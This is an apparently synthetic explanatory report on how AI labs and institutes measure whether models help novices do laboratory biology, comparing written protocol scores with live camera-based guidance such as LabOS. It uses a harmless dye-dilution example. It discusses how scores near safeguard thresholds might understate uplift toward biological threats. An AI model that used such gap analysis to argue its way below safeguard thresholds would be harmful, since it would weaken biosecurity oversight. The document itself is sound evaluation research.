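# Live AI guidance at the laboratory bench compared with written protocol scores

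## What is being compared, and what would it mean for a paper score to understate help?

AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write laboratory instructions, suggest why an experiment failed and, more recently, watch an experiment through a camera and talk to the person doing it. The companies that build these models, along with government institutes and outside research groups, mostly measure laboratory skill on paper. They ask the model a question or request instructions, then grade the text. This grade is a static score, meaning that nobody carries out the instructions. A beginner at the bench may get more or less help from the same model than the score implies. Any such gap matters most in biology, where developers and governments want to know whether a model could enable an unskilled person to do dangerous work.

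### One row of tubes, four kinds of help

A dilution series is a harmless example of bench work. A beginner is given yellow food dye, water and a row of empty tubes, and has to fill the tubes so that each holds dye ten times weaker than the one before. The beginner measures the liquid with a micropipette, a hand-held tool that draws up and releases a very small set volume. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a 15-sample series of the dye tartrazine as the opening exercise of its bench trial. Participants passed only if every dilution came within 5% of the correct strength and repeat samples agreed equally closely.

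A beginner making a series of tenfold dilutions can easily make two kinds of mistake. A plan error is a mistake in what the worker sets out to do. For example, a tenfold dilution needs 100 microlitres of dye in 900 of water, but a beginner might plan to put 100 into 1,000, which gives one part in eleven however carefully they pipette. An execution error is a mistake in carrying out a sound plan. A micropipette's plunger has two stops, one for drawing liquid up and a deeper one for pushing out the last drop, and a beginner who presses to the deeper stop before drawing takes up too much. If they draw 110 microlitres each time instead of 100, the first dilution is about 9% too strong. Each tube gets its dye from the one before, so the excess compounds, and the fifth is more than 50% too strong.

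Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) made much the same distinction in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, where they reviewed the records of the Hong trial. They separated people who went to the bench with the wrong plan from people who had a workable plan and still failed.

The oldest kind of help for a beginner is a written protocol. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, defines a protocol as step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. A model writing one has only the request to work from. It has no information about which pipette is on the bench or how the beginner holds it, and it can help only before the work starts. A good protocol gets the 100 and the 900 right. It may also warn about the two stops, but a warning read at a desk is easy to forget ten minutes later with a full tip in hand.

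With text chat, the beginner can stop, type a question and get an answer, so the model now has whatever the beginner thinks to report. If the beginner types "My third tube looks too dark", the model will list possible causes, and a mistake with the plunger may well be among them. But a beginner who has never heard of the plunger's deeper stop has no reason to mention pressing it, and the model can't respond until the beginner asks.

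Uploading a photo improves on this because it can show the colour of the tubes, the volume on the pipette's dial or the level of liquid in the tip without the beginner having to find the right words. The UK AI Security Institute built a set of test questions that pair pictures with the sort of question a novice would ask, because non-experts may struggle to interpret a protocol from text alone. Participants with AI access in the trial by Hong and colleagues could also chat using text and photos. But the beginner decides when to take the picture, usually after something already looks wrong, so a photo can show that a tube is dark but not the thumb movement that made it dark.

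Live guidance means that the model receives video or speech during the work, so it can respond before the step is over. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one version, LabOS, a system from teams at Stanford and Princeton. The worker wears glasses that stream video of the bench, the software compares the video with the written protocol, and a voice talks the worker through each step and flags lapses in technique. In the dye task, the model could in principle detect the plunger going down too far before the liquid reaches the next tube. Fixing the mistake then takes a second or two and perhaps a fresh tip, while fixing it after the fifth tube means redoing the whole series. But the model may miss the slip, or it may raise a false alarm, correcting a beginner who has done nothing wrong.

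### Who counts as a novice, and what counts as a gain

A novice has little or no hands-on laboratory experience, but the studies set different limits. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave computer-based problems to people with little to no experience of complex biological experiments. Hong and colleagues allowed up to two weeks of earlier hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that recruited employees who had never worked at a biology bench.

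Part of what novices lack is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn by doing or watching and seldom write down, such as the feel of a pipette plunger's first stop. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) ranks such skills by how hard they are to acquire. It puts pipetting and serial dilution at the easy end, taking days of practice with supervision and weeks without, and diagnosing failures that no manual covers at the hard end, taking years. There is still dispute over how much of a barrier this know-how is.

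Uplift is how much more successful a person is with the AI than with only the internet or some other stated alternative. Romero-Severson and colleagues use "real uplift" only for gains in what a person can do in a laboratory, not for gains in what the person knows or can plan.

There are two common ways to measure the help. Suppose 80 beginners attempt the dye series, 40 with live guidance and 40 with the internet alone, and 24 of the guided group succeed against 16 of the others. The success rates are 60% and 40%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio, 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so guided beginners were one and a half times as likely to succeed. (The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.) Subtracting the second rate from the first gives the difference in success rates, 20 percentage points.

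On a harder task, perhaps only 6 guided beginners succeed, against 4 in the other group. The rates are now 15% and 10%. The risk ratio is still 1.5, but the difference has shrunk to 5 percentage points, so the ratio alone suggests a much bigger practical effect than there was. With counts this small, one more failure in the guided group and one more success in the other would have left both groups with five successes and a ratio of 1.0. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as, roughly, the range of ratios compatible with the data. For 24 against 16, it runs from about 0.95 to 2.4. For 6 against 4, it runs from about 0.5 to 4.9, so guidance could have halved the success rate or nearly quintupled it.

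The comparison group matters just as much. If the second group has text and photo chat instead of the internet alone, the ratio measures what the camera and voice add to a model the beginner could already consult. This added help could be small even where the total help from AI is large.

### Why evaluators want to know

Developers have written rules based on how much a model helps unskilled people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known threats, beyond what they could manage with the tools available in 2021. A model at that level needs safeguards against misuse before release. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who may know rather more than a trial participant. Anthropic uses a similar threshold. In 2026 it judged that its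 model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

These rules now apply alongside legal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes how the company's practices correspond to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, while keeping the earlier framework as the foundation.

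Scores on virology questions influenced developers' recent moves to add safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, assessed whether developers' tests really measure help to an amateur. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists guiding experiments among the abilities open to misuse, and describes physical access to laboratories and materials as a barrier, but not an absolute one.

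Time is the main obstacle to testing beginners at a bench for every new model. In an account published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the Hong trial's senior authors writes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, including eight weeks at the bench, and four new leading models came out during that time.

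Cost is a weaker reason to prefer written tests over a trial than one might expect. The trial cost $1.9 million, by METR's figures, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, two leading sets of biology questions. Once the questions exist, an evaluator can put them to every new model for very little money and compare the results. But this advantage wears off, because a test is reassuring when experts pass it and models fail, and models have been overtaking the experts within months.

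OpenAI's approach is to rely on fast tests that it can repeat for each model, and to check them occasionally with deeper studies. METR proposes something similar, with trials perhaps twice a year. Under either arrangement, evaluators use static scores in place of bench results most of the time, which works only if they know how far the scores are off and in which direction.

### Three things "understate" can mean

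People who say that static scores understate help can have quite different claims in mind.

One claim is that a person working with the model outperforms the model working alone. If a model gets 60 questions right out of 100 and a beginner using it gets 70, the model's own score understates what the pair can do. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, which doesn't require a laboratory because both scores come from the same test. It is easy to confuse this claim with uplift, which is how much better the beginner does with the model than without it. If the beginner scores 20 with the internet and 50 with the model, the uplift is large, but the pair still scores below the model's 60, so the model's score doesn't understate what the pair can do.

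Another claim is that live guidance raises real success at the bench by more than the scores would lead one to expect. This is harder to test than it looks, because a protocol that earns 9 points out of 10 is not a forecast that 90% of beginners will succeed with it. Someone has to turn the score into a prediction that a trial can check. Suppose experts look at a model's scores and predict that live guidance will raise success on the dye task from 40% to 50%, and a trial then finds 60%. The scores, as those experts read them, understated the gain by 10 percentage points. This result depends heavily on the experts' judgment, which is one reason to collect their predictions before the trial begins.

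The claim with the most direct consequences for policy is about thresholds. Suppose a developer adds safeguards only to models that score 70 or more, and a model scores 62. If a beginner with live guidance from that model could do what the threshold exists to prevent, the developer would wrongly leave the model without those safeguards. An eight-point error changes the decision here because the score is close to the threshold, whereas a thirty-point error might not matter for a model far below it. Once a developer has judged that a model is over a threshold, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, a low score can no longer cause that mistake, so the concern is with models still judged to be below it.

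Scores systematically understate help only if they come out too low across different tasks and different models, which no single experiment can establish. If scores understated the gain by 10 points on pipetting and overstated it by 10 on a task that is mostly calculation, they would be unreliable but not systematically low. An evaluator can add a margin to scores that always come out too low, but no fixed margin can correct scores that are too low on some tasks and too high on others.

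There is a decent argument that paper scores understate how much a model helps at the bench. A static test usually captures one exchange, while a real user, as Zhang and colleagues point out, can spend hours questioning several models and refining a plan. With a camera, the model may also catch handling mistakes that a written answer could not correct.

A paper score could also overstate how much the AI would help a novice. Experts write most of the test questions, in technical language, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask next or recognise a wrong answer. Even with a perfect answer, the novice still has to carry out the procedure by hand.

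Bench trials can also overstate or understate how much a model helps. METR warns that participants may be slow to learn how to get good help from a model. A trial would then measure less uplift than practised users could get. A gap between a paper score and a trial result therefore doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

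## How are written protocols scored, and what does the score leave out?

Whether a written protocol's score is too high or too low depends a good deal on how evaluators produce it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about its procedure for an outsider to follow it from the request to the final score.

### From a request to a mark out of ten

AISI tests protocol writing with what it calls long-form tasks, which Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe in *Long-Form Tasks* (from before February 2025). The model receives a broad goal and has to write complete instructions for reaching it. In their example, the goal is to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without the new gene spreading to other plants through pollen. A good answer is more than 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, about ten times the length of an answer to an ordinary test question. Pencharz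 and colleagues expect a human expert to need several hours to write a perfect one.

Some runs end with the model's first answer. In others the model revises its draft, either in response to a fixed list of general follow-up questions or after a second copy of the same model has criticised it. AISI also varies whether the model relies on its training alone or can also read the web or a set of papers picked by experts. Access to the chosen papers raised the estimated likelihood of success by 30% for the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by very little for OpenAI's o1-preview. Getting a model to give the best help it can is known as elicitation, and a static score always reflects one particular attempt at it.

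Experts then write a rubric with requirements for each mark from 0 to 10. Each mark also includes the requirements of all lower marks, and the grader stops at the first requirement the protocol fails. Suppose a rubric for the dye series requires the right volumes for a 4, mixing each tube for a 5, fresh pipette tips for an 8 and a check of the finished series for a 10. A protocol that leaves out only the mixing gets a 4, and so does one that leaves out everything after the volumes. To tell such protocols apart, AISI also gives partial credit. The protocol earns one to four points for each requirement it meets, depending on the requirement's importance and difficulty.

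AISI intends the main score to track how likely the protocol is to work if someone carries it out exactly as written. A 10 means near-certain success. Anything below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing, so the protocol would fail unless somebody corrected it. A 4 therefore means failure as written, not a 40% chance of success, though a single added sentence might be enough to fix the protocol. AISI calls protocols that score 5 or more "feasible", and it first saw models write them in late 2024.

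### How reliable is the marking?

Language models do most of the scoring. In the petunia exercise, the grading model scored each protocol ten times and AISI took the median. By this measure, 86% of o1-preview's protocols and 61% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were feasible.

AISI gave a small sample of these "feasible" protocols to human experts, who downgraded more than 70% of them. A downgraded protocol could still score 5 or above, since a drop from 8 to 6 counts, but the result is a good reason not to take the 86% at face value. Many of the protocols used a generic version of one component where the rubric required a named one, and the grading model had not marked them down for it. The experts kept closely to the rubric rather than applying their own standards.

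How much such a detail matters depends on who does the work. An experienced plant scientist would choose a suitable version of the component, perhaps without noticing the gap, whereas a novice may not know there is a choice to make. The rubric produces a single mark, although the same text arguably deserves a different one for each reader.

The grader marks down a protocol that uses a sound method the rubric's writers didn't think of. It also sometimes gives credit for information that isn't in the answer, and it can't check facts.

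A grader does not have to be lenient. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* describes preliminary checks in which an automatic grader scored models' answers about as well as human experts did, though RAND wants a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. Pencharz and colleagues also got their grader to correlate strongly with experts, but only after several rounds of rewriting. Little of that effort carries over to a new task, so an evaluator who has checked the grader on petunias still has to check it on the next procedure.

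### Why a laboratory check with skilled hands is not enough

AISI has also tested selected protocols in a real laboratory to see whether the rubric's scores reflect what works in practice, and found that the protocols could work. This is valuable because a protocol can read well and still be impossible to carry out. But unless novices do the lab work, the tests provide little evidence about whether a novice could follow the protocol.

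A dye protocol might say, "Mix, then transfer 100 microlitres to the next tube." A trained technician draws the liquid from the plunger's first stop, keeps the tip below the surface, and starts again after noticing a bubble, though the protocol mentions none of this. If the series comes out right, the plan was sound, but the result also depended on the technician's skill. A beginner following the same protocol could fail at the first tube. Trained people also correct instructions as they work, for instance by mixing a tube when the protocol omits that step, and may not report it.

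In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes to a molecular cloning protocol and human scientists carried them out. The protocol became 79 times as efficient, which is strong evidence that the model's ideas were good. But the check didn't involve novices, so it doesn't show how much someone with no lab experience would have gained from those ideas.

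Checking only a few protocols also leaves the success rate uncertain. Even if the true rate were only 55%, a team that tried five protocols would see all five work about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The choice of protocols matters too. Trying those with high marks can reveal that a grader is too generous, but finding out whether a protocol with a 4 would have worked requires trying that one as well.

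### Questions about experiments that went wrong

Many evaluators ask shorter questions instead. Rodriques (2024) announced *LAB-Bench*, a set of 2,457 questions in eight categories from the research organisation FutureHouse. In ProtocolQA, the category closest to bench work, each question presents a protocol containing a mistake, describes the disappointing result and asks what change would fix it. A harmless equivalent would be a dye protocol that calls for 1,000 microlitres of water instead of 900, leaving the tubes too pale.

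The mistake in a ProtocolQA question is always in the text, which makes it a plan error. A beginner who presses a pipette's plunger too far makes an execution error, which rereading the protocol won't reveal because the protocol is correct. A model could therefore get full marks on ProtocolQA without ever having diagnosed an execution error.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in work with viruses, and many of its questions include an image. According to the test's paper, it has 322 questions, and expert virologists scored 22.1% on average. A model can therefore beat the experts and still get most of the questions wrong, which is a serious problem for a novice who can't recognise a bad answer.

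AISI's troubleshooting questions are open-ended and imitate common problems in setting up an experiment or checking whether it has worked. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry ones. A model first outscored them in mid-2024. By the time of AISI's trends report, which covers models released up to October 2025, every leading model it tested outscored the experts, and the best scored almost 90% higher than they did. Relative to the biology experts' 44%, that is a score of roughly 83%.

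AISI writes in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that expert-level knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support that PhD researchers give.

### Adding pictures

AISI's photo-based questions are closer to bench work than text-only questions are. They cover tasks such as finding colonies (visible clumps of microbes) in a dish, dealing with contamination and reading test equipment. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three sets of questions. Until shortly before AISI's report, models did far worse than a PhD student from a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 they outscored the experts for the first time.

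An evaluator who wants to ask a model about contamination supplies a photo that shows it. A beginner has to decide alone what to photograph and may choose the wrong dish, so in this respect a photo test probably overstates how well the model would perform with a beginner.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on 6 November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, a test of 100 routine tasks on raw experimental data. Earlier tests mostly use charts and images that scientists selected for their papers, while everyday laboratory work produces ambiguous images and conflicting observations. According to *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, OpenAI built the tasks from real experiments with the enzyme-design company Ligo. The tasks include photographs of colonies, microscope images, instrument readings and pictures of gels,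 which show pieces of DNA as bands sorted by size.

GPT-6 Astra averaged 66.7% on BioBasicsBench with extra reasoning enabled, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 43.8%. The improvement is large, but the remaining errors would still mislead a beginner. In one task, Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. A beginner who saw its accurate description of the bands would have good reason to trust that choice. In another task, it missed some colonies and counted blank spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. OpenAI cautions that the higher score doesn't mean the model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory.

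### A video can be static too

A model can now also show a beginner what to do. *LabInstruct* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that generate a short demonstration video from a single photograph of a laboratory bench and a written instruction. About half of the 204 tasks consist of one experimental step, with a video of around 4 seconds. The rest are procedures of four to ten actions, with a video of around 12 seconds.

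The video looks much more like live guidance than a written protocol does, and it may convey things that text can't, such as the angle of a pipette or how far a thumb moves. But the model is shown the bench only once, before the work begins, so if the worker presses the plunger too far, the video continues unchanged. Like a written protocol, it can't correct mistakes as they happen, so a grade for it is a static score.

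Fu and colleagues calculate the score for each video as follows:

S = S_core × C × G_scene × G_safety

S_core combines marks for whether objects stay the same, the actions are right, the actions have the right effects and the physics is plausible. C is 1 if the video meets every essential requirement, 0.5 if it misses one and 0 if it misses two or more. The last two factors are each 1 or 0, and the whole score is 0 if the workspace changes inexplicably or the video shows something unsafe. So a video with an S_core of 80 scores 40 if it misses one essential requirement and 0 if it misses two.

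The best model, MiniMax H3, scored 44.3 across all tasks when judged by humans. On the longer procedures, it scored 94.6 for keeping objects consistent but only 63.8 for getting the actions right. The videos often looked convincing but had steps missing or in the wrong order, and a person learning the procedure from them would struggle to notice.

Fu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol mark the videos, and it generally gave higher marks than people did. It gave the best model 46.3, close to the human score of 44.3, but it gave LTX 2.3, one of the weakest, 22.1 where people gave 3.0. The automatic marks ranked the three strongest models in the same order as the human marks did, so they were a fair guide to which model was best, though they didn't reliably show how bad the weak ones were.

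### Which way each omission pushes the score

Even a written test marked without error leaves out much of what happens when a beginner uses a model at the bench. Some of these gaps make the score too high as a measure of how useful the model is in practice, and others make it too low.

Written tests leave out the worker's own wording, and this mostly makes scores too high. A test question on the dye series might say that every tube is further above its intended strength than the one before, which practically gives away a repeated pipetting error. A beginner is more likely to ask why the third tube looks dark. Liu, Ho and colleagues similarly complain in *LifeSciBench* that biology tests usually ask narrow questions, while real work is often ambiguous. Their own 750 tasks are meant to be more realistic, but experts wrote those too. AISI's photo questions come somewhat closer to a novice's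 wording, and Pencharz and colleagues want to go further by taking questions from the records of trials with real users.

Written protocol scores leave out the follow-up questions a worker would ask, which makes the scores too low. Under AISI's rubric, one missing component can limit a protocol to 2 out of 10, even if the model would have supplied it in answer to a single question. AISI's fixed follow-ups and model critic partly correct for this, but the critic is the same model with no outside information, so it may well miss the same component. Pencharz and colleagues suggest counting "nudges" instead. A critic that has seen the rubric would hint at one missing item at a time, and the score would be the number of hints the model needs to reach a 10.

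Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, give an idea of how much a hint can do. Their test, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench despite the name, gives models the records of a real research project and asks what experiment to run next. In September 2026 the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, yet one-sentence hints showed that the models had the relevant knowledge. The catch is that somebody has to know which hint to give. An expert often will, and a novice often won't, so the score probably understates the help an expert could get by more than it understates the help a novice could get. (Whether people working with a model do better than the model alone is a question for trials, and AISI has found that non-experts write better protocols with AI than with the internet alone.)

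A protocol can earn full marks for naming the right instrument, but a beginner may find a different version on the bench, with different buttons. If the beginner has only the printed protocol, the score is too high. If the beginner can send an AI model a photo of the control panel and ask which button to press, the AI may solve the problem in seconds, but the protocol's score doesn't count that help.

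**Manual skill.** A score that ignores handling overestimates a beginner's chance of success. Handling is difficult even for machines. DeepTech also reports on AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a November 2026 test in which seven models proposed experiments and automated laboratories carried them out, 4,079 times in all. One task was to dispense measured amounts of resin. As the resin got thicker, the share of attempts that met the standard fell from 86.9% to 32.9%. But the score could underestimate how much a model can help, because it doesn't count any coaching that improves the beginner's handling.

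Protocol scores don't include trial and error, which Pencharz and colleagues think is probably a major bottleneck in real experiments. They say it is unclear whether long-form tasks predict how much a model helps in a laboratory. The omission makes low scores too low, because a worker whose first attempt fails can go back to the model, find the missing component and try again. It tends to make high scores too high, because a good protocol can still fail when the worker carries it out, and success then depends on whether the model can work out why.

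AISLE suggests that models are uneven at this. In some runs the organisers secretly made the pipetting inaccurate partway through, as if a beginner had started pressing the plunger too far. The models received only the resulting measurements. They got back to their target in 12 of the 20 runs where the change had a real effect. Gemini, which had been the best at optimising recipes on the real equipment, did not recover in any of its three runs. Claude repeated an old recipe and correctly concluded from the changed result that something was different, but it kept mixing old and new data and recovered only in the last round. Kimi also noticed the inconsistency but attributed it to noise.

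## How does a live assistant watch an experiment, and how well does it spot mistakes?

The models in the AISLE test had to detect inaccurate pipetting from measurements alone. A live assistant should have better evidence because it can watch the pipetting through a camera. How much this helps a beginner depends on whether the assistant responds in time and how many of its warnings are wrong.

### From the glasses to a warning

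LabOS, the smart-glasses system from Stanford and Princeton, is an example of such an assistant. Cong, Smerkous and colleagues (2025) describe it in *LabOS* and give the technical details in their *Supplementary Methods and Notes*.

Before the work begins, someone loads a protocol, which LabOS stores as a chain of steps. Each step has an instruction, any key settings such as a temperature, and a pointer to the next step. For the dye series, one step might be "put 900 microlitres of water in tube 2" and the next "add 100 microlitres from tube 1".

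The glasses weigh less than 85 grams and stream what the wearer sees and hears to a server. The server receives the video in segments of about 5 to 10 seconds and passes them to a vision-language model, which takes images or video and text as input and produces text. At four frames per second, the model receives 20 to 40 still images per segment.

To spot mistakes, the model has to work out which step of the protocol the images show. *Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant* (2025), a survey of assistants that use a head-mounted camera, explains that a step can look plausible by itself and still be a mistake if it comes at the wrong time. For example, moving dye from tube 2 to tube 3 is correct only after the beginner has mixed tube 2.

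The model then checks whether the worker is doing the step correctly. If not, it identifies the type of error and the setting affected, and suggests the smallest fix. If the step is complete, it suggests the next one. The server sends the result to the glasses, where an app displays it or reads it aloud. The worker can reply by voice, gaze or gesture, for instance to have an instruction repeated, without touching a screen with gloved hands.

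A departure from the protocol isn't always a mistake. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, argues that a usable assistant must distinguish acceptable variation from a true deviation. For example, a beginner can fill every tube with water before touching the dye without doing any harm, but skipping the mixing spoils the series, even though it may look like the smaller change on video.

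### What a check every few seconds can catch

LabOS calls its model about every 5 to 10 seconds, which amounts to about 1,440 to 2,880 checks in a four-hour session. If the worker does almost everything right and the model raises a false alarm at 1% of the checks, the worker would get about 14 to 29 false alarms, or one every 8 to 17 minutes.

False warnings would probably come in clusters, because a model that mistakes a reflection on a tube for a bubble may make the same mistake at the next few checks. Software can suppress repeated warnings, but it may then also suppress one about a real error that the worker hasn't fixed.

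Checking less often reduces needless warnings but delays real ones. Suppose a beginner presses the plunger too far, and the slip takes up the first two seconds of a ten-second segment. The model can't receive the full segment until eight seconds after the slip ends, and it then has to analyse the images and send a reply. By then the extra dye may be in the next tube. The warning comes too late to prevent the mistake, but it still helps because the beginner can redo one tube instead of four.

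Mistakes that last longer are easier to detect. A pipette set to the wrong volume stays that way until somebody changes the dial, so the model has several chances to detect the error, while a thumb movement that lasts half a second appears in about two frames.

The supplementary notes mention targets for the delay but give no figures. After a network interruption, LabOS marks the recovered video as "late" and keeps it for the record. This is useful to someone reviewing the experiment but not to the person at the bench.

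### How well did general models read laboratory video?

Cong and colleagues built a test called LabSuperVision to find out whether existing models could monitor experiments. It has more than 200 video sessions of researchers working in biology and materials laboratories, filmed with smart glasses or action cameras. Most last 2 to 10 minutes, and the longest lasts 45. Five experts marked where each step began and ended, noted important settings and materials, and labelled errors by type, such as a lapse in sterile technique or a wrong waiting time. Half of the videos contain errors.

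The models had two tasks. In protocol matching, they wrote out the procedure shown in the video, and graders compared it with the reference protocol. In error finding, the models listed the worker's mistakes. Human experts and GPT-5 both scored each answer from 0 to 5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at protocol matching, scoring 2.86 according to the main paper. The table in the *Supplementary Methods and Notes* lists scores of 2.40 from the human experts and 1.60 from GPT-5, and neither document explains the difference. On this scale, a 3 means the model broadly captured the procedure but missed or garbled some key steps, and a 2 means it made significant omissions or errors in several steps.

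The experts gave GPT-4o 2.03 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.97 for finding errors. The other two models scored 1.17 and 0.63. A score of 2 on this measure means the model found few of the real errors or reported several that were wrong or invented, and was unreliable overall.

Even those scores may overstate how well the models spot mistakes. The marking scheme gives 5 to a model that correctly reports no errors in a clean video, and 0 to one that finds none of the errors in a faulty video. If the scored videos were evenly split between clean and faulty, a model that always answered "no errors" would average 2.5 and beat all four models. The scheme is right to reward silence when nothing is wrong, but a single average doesn't show whether a model missed real errors or invented false ones, which have quite different effects at the bench.

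The models could also examine the whole recording before answering. In this respect LabSuperVision is easier than guiding a live experiment, where the assistant has only the footage so far.

### What "over 90%" measures

Because the general models did so poorly, Cong and colleagues trained their own, starting from Qwen-VL, an openly available vision-language model. They first trained it on laboratory videos paired with text. These included 38,200 clips from FineBio, a collection of biology experiment videos labeled by experts, and 12,000 video protocols from JoVE, a journal that publishes methods as videos.

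In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question. Fixed rules then gave each answer a reward, r, for such things as naming the correct step or correction. The training method compares each reward with the other seven:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all eight answers are equally wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the method works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

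The largest version, with 235 billion parameters, scored over 90% for error detection, ahead of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Supplementary Methods and Notes* define this score as the share of video segments that the model correctly classified as following or violating the protocol. The team measured it on 2,000 clips that it had kept out of the training. The clips came from its own laboratories and showed procedures such as pipetting and centrifugation.

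The 90% is the share of clips the model judged correctly, which may differ from the share of errors it caught. Cong and colleagues report neither the mix of clips nor a separate false-alarm rate. If half of the 2,000 clips contained a violation, the model's 200 wrong answers could all be false alarms, or one for every five clean clips, but they could also all be missed errors. If nine-tenths of the clips were clean, a model that never gave a warning would also score 90%.

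In a middle case, the model is wrong on 10% of clean clips and 10% of faulty ones. A four-hour session has 1,440 checks at the slower rate, and perhaps 20 of them contain a real mistake. The model catches 18 of the 20 but also raises 142 false alarms on the other 1,420. Only about one warning in nine is genuine, and a beginner has no easy way to tell which one.

In demonstrations, LabOS flagged lapses in sterile technique and wrong waiting times during real cell experiments, and junior scientists have worked with its guidance. The whole process, from watching an experiment to guiding the scientist, can therefore work, but a few successful examples aren't enough to tell how often it fails.

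### Newer tests count false alarms and timing

The models that Cong and colleagues tested on LabSuperVision date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. But newer tests based on laboratory material mostly don't test live watching. *LabOPBench* (2026) has 756 expert-written questions drawn from real work in organic synthesis and materials science, and the eight models tested on it were substantially limited in making decisions from the evidence. *SciVideoBench* (2025) has 1,000 questions about recorded experiments. In both, the model responds to a question, so it doesn't have to decide when to speak.

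The evidence on whether models speak at the right time comes from cooking, assembly and other everyday tasks, which are an imperfect substitute for bench work. Hand movements in a kitchen are larger and the ingredients are easier to tell apart, but a laboratory protocol gives the model a stricter standard to check against. It is unclear which difference matters more.

*GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models at moments when guidance was due and at moments when silence was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised a false alarm at 36% of all the moments tested and failed to respond at 6%. Fewer than half of the moments called for silence, so it spoke at most of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Gemini 3 Pro raised fewer false alarms (19%) but failed to respond more often (22%). GPT-5.2 fell between the two, with false alarms at 31% and failures to respond at 17%.

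The models were also better at giving the next instruction than at spotting errors. Out of 100, Gemini 3 Pro scored 33 on routine instructions, 20 on pointing out errors and 23 on correcting them. In one example, someone making a pizza in a mug needed a correction, but most of the models that responded went on to a later step of the recipe.

Liu and colleagues also varied how often they queried Gemini 3 Pro. It raised false alarms about half the time whether they queried it every half second, every second or every two seconds. Needless interruptions therefore depended almost entirely on the number of queries, and came to roughly 62, 29 and 16 a minute respectively. Checking more often to catch quick slips means more needless interruptions unless the false-alarm rate per check also falls.

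In the main test, the models received a correct record of the conversation so far. When they had to rely on their own earlier remarks instead, Gemini 3 Pro's missed responses rose from 23% to 36% of the moments tested, though its false alarms fell slightly. Missed responses from ByteDance's Doubao rose from 6% to 51%. Early mistakes left the models with a misleading record of where the person was in the task, and no one corrects that record when an assistant is used at the bench.

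*PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many mistakes a system could catch while keeping false alarms within a set limit. The researchers adjusted each system on separate recordings until it met the limit, then tested it on new ones. With the limit at 0.1 false alarms per minute, PROVIA caught 15.4% of the mistakes in a set of cooking videos, and the best of the other systems caught 12.8%. On HoloAssist, a collection of recordings in which instructors guide people through manual tasks, PROVIA caught 3.4% and the best of the others caught 1.5%.

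A limit of 0.1 false alarms per minute allows 24 in four hours, close to what a 1% false-alarm rate would produce in LabOS. PROVIA is a specialised research system, so a large general model might do better or worse, but the result shows how many more mistakes a system can miss when its false alarms are kept to that level.

PROVIA also accounts for how a mistake changes what comes after it, which a simple checklist handles badly. The system keeps one record of what the person did and another of how far the procedure has correctly advanced. In the dye series, an assistant that marks a tube with too much dye as done will go on to give sensible-sounding instructions for a series that has already failed.

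Earlier tests didn't cover this problem because their recordings were cut at the first mistake. In one large set of assembly videos, 73% of the mistakes came after an earlier one. Cutting the recordings also revealed where the mistakes were, so Wen and colleagues could get a perfect score on two such tests with a rule that flagged mistakes at fixed times and never used the video.

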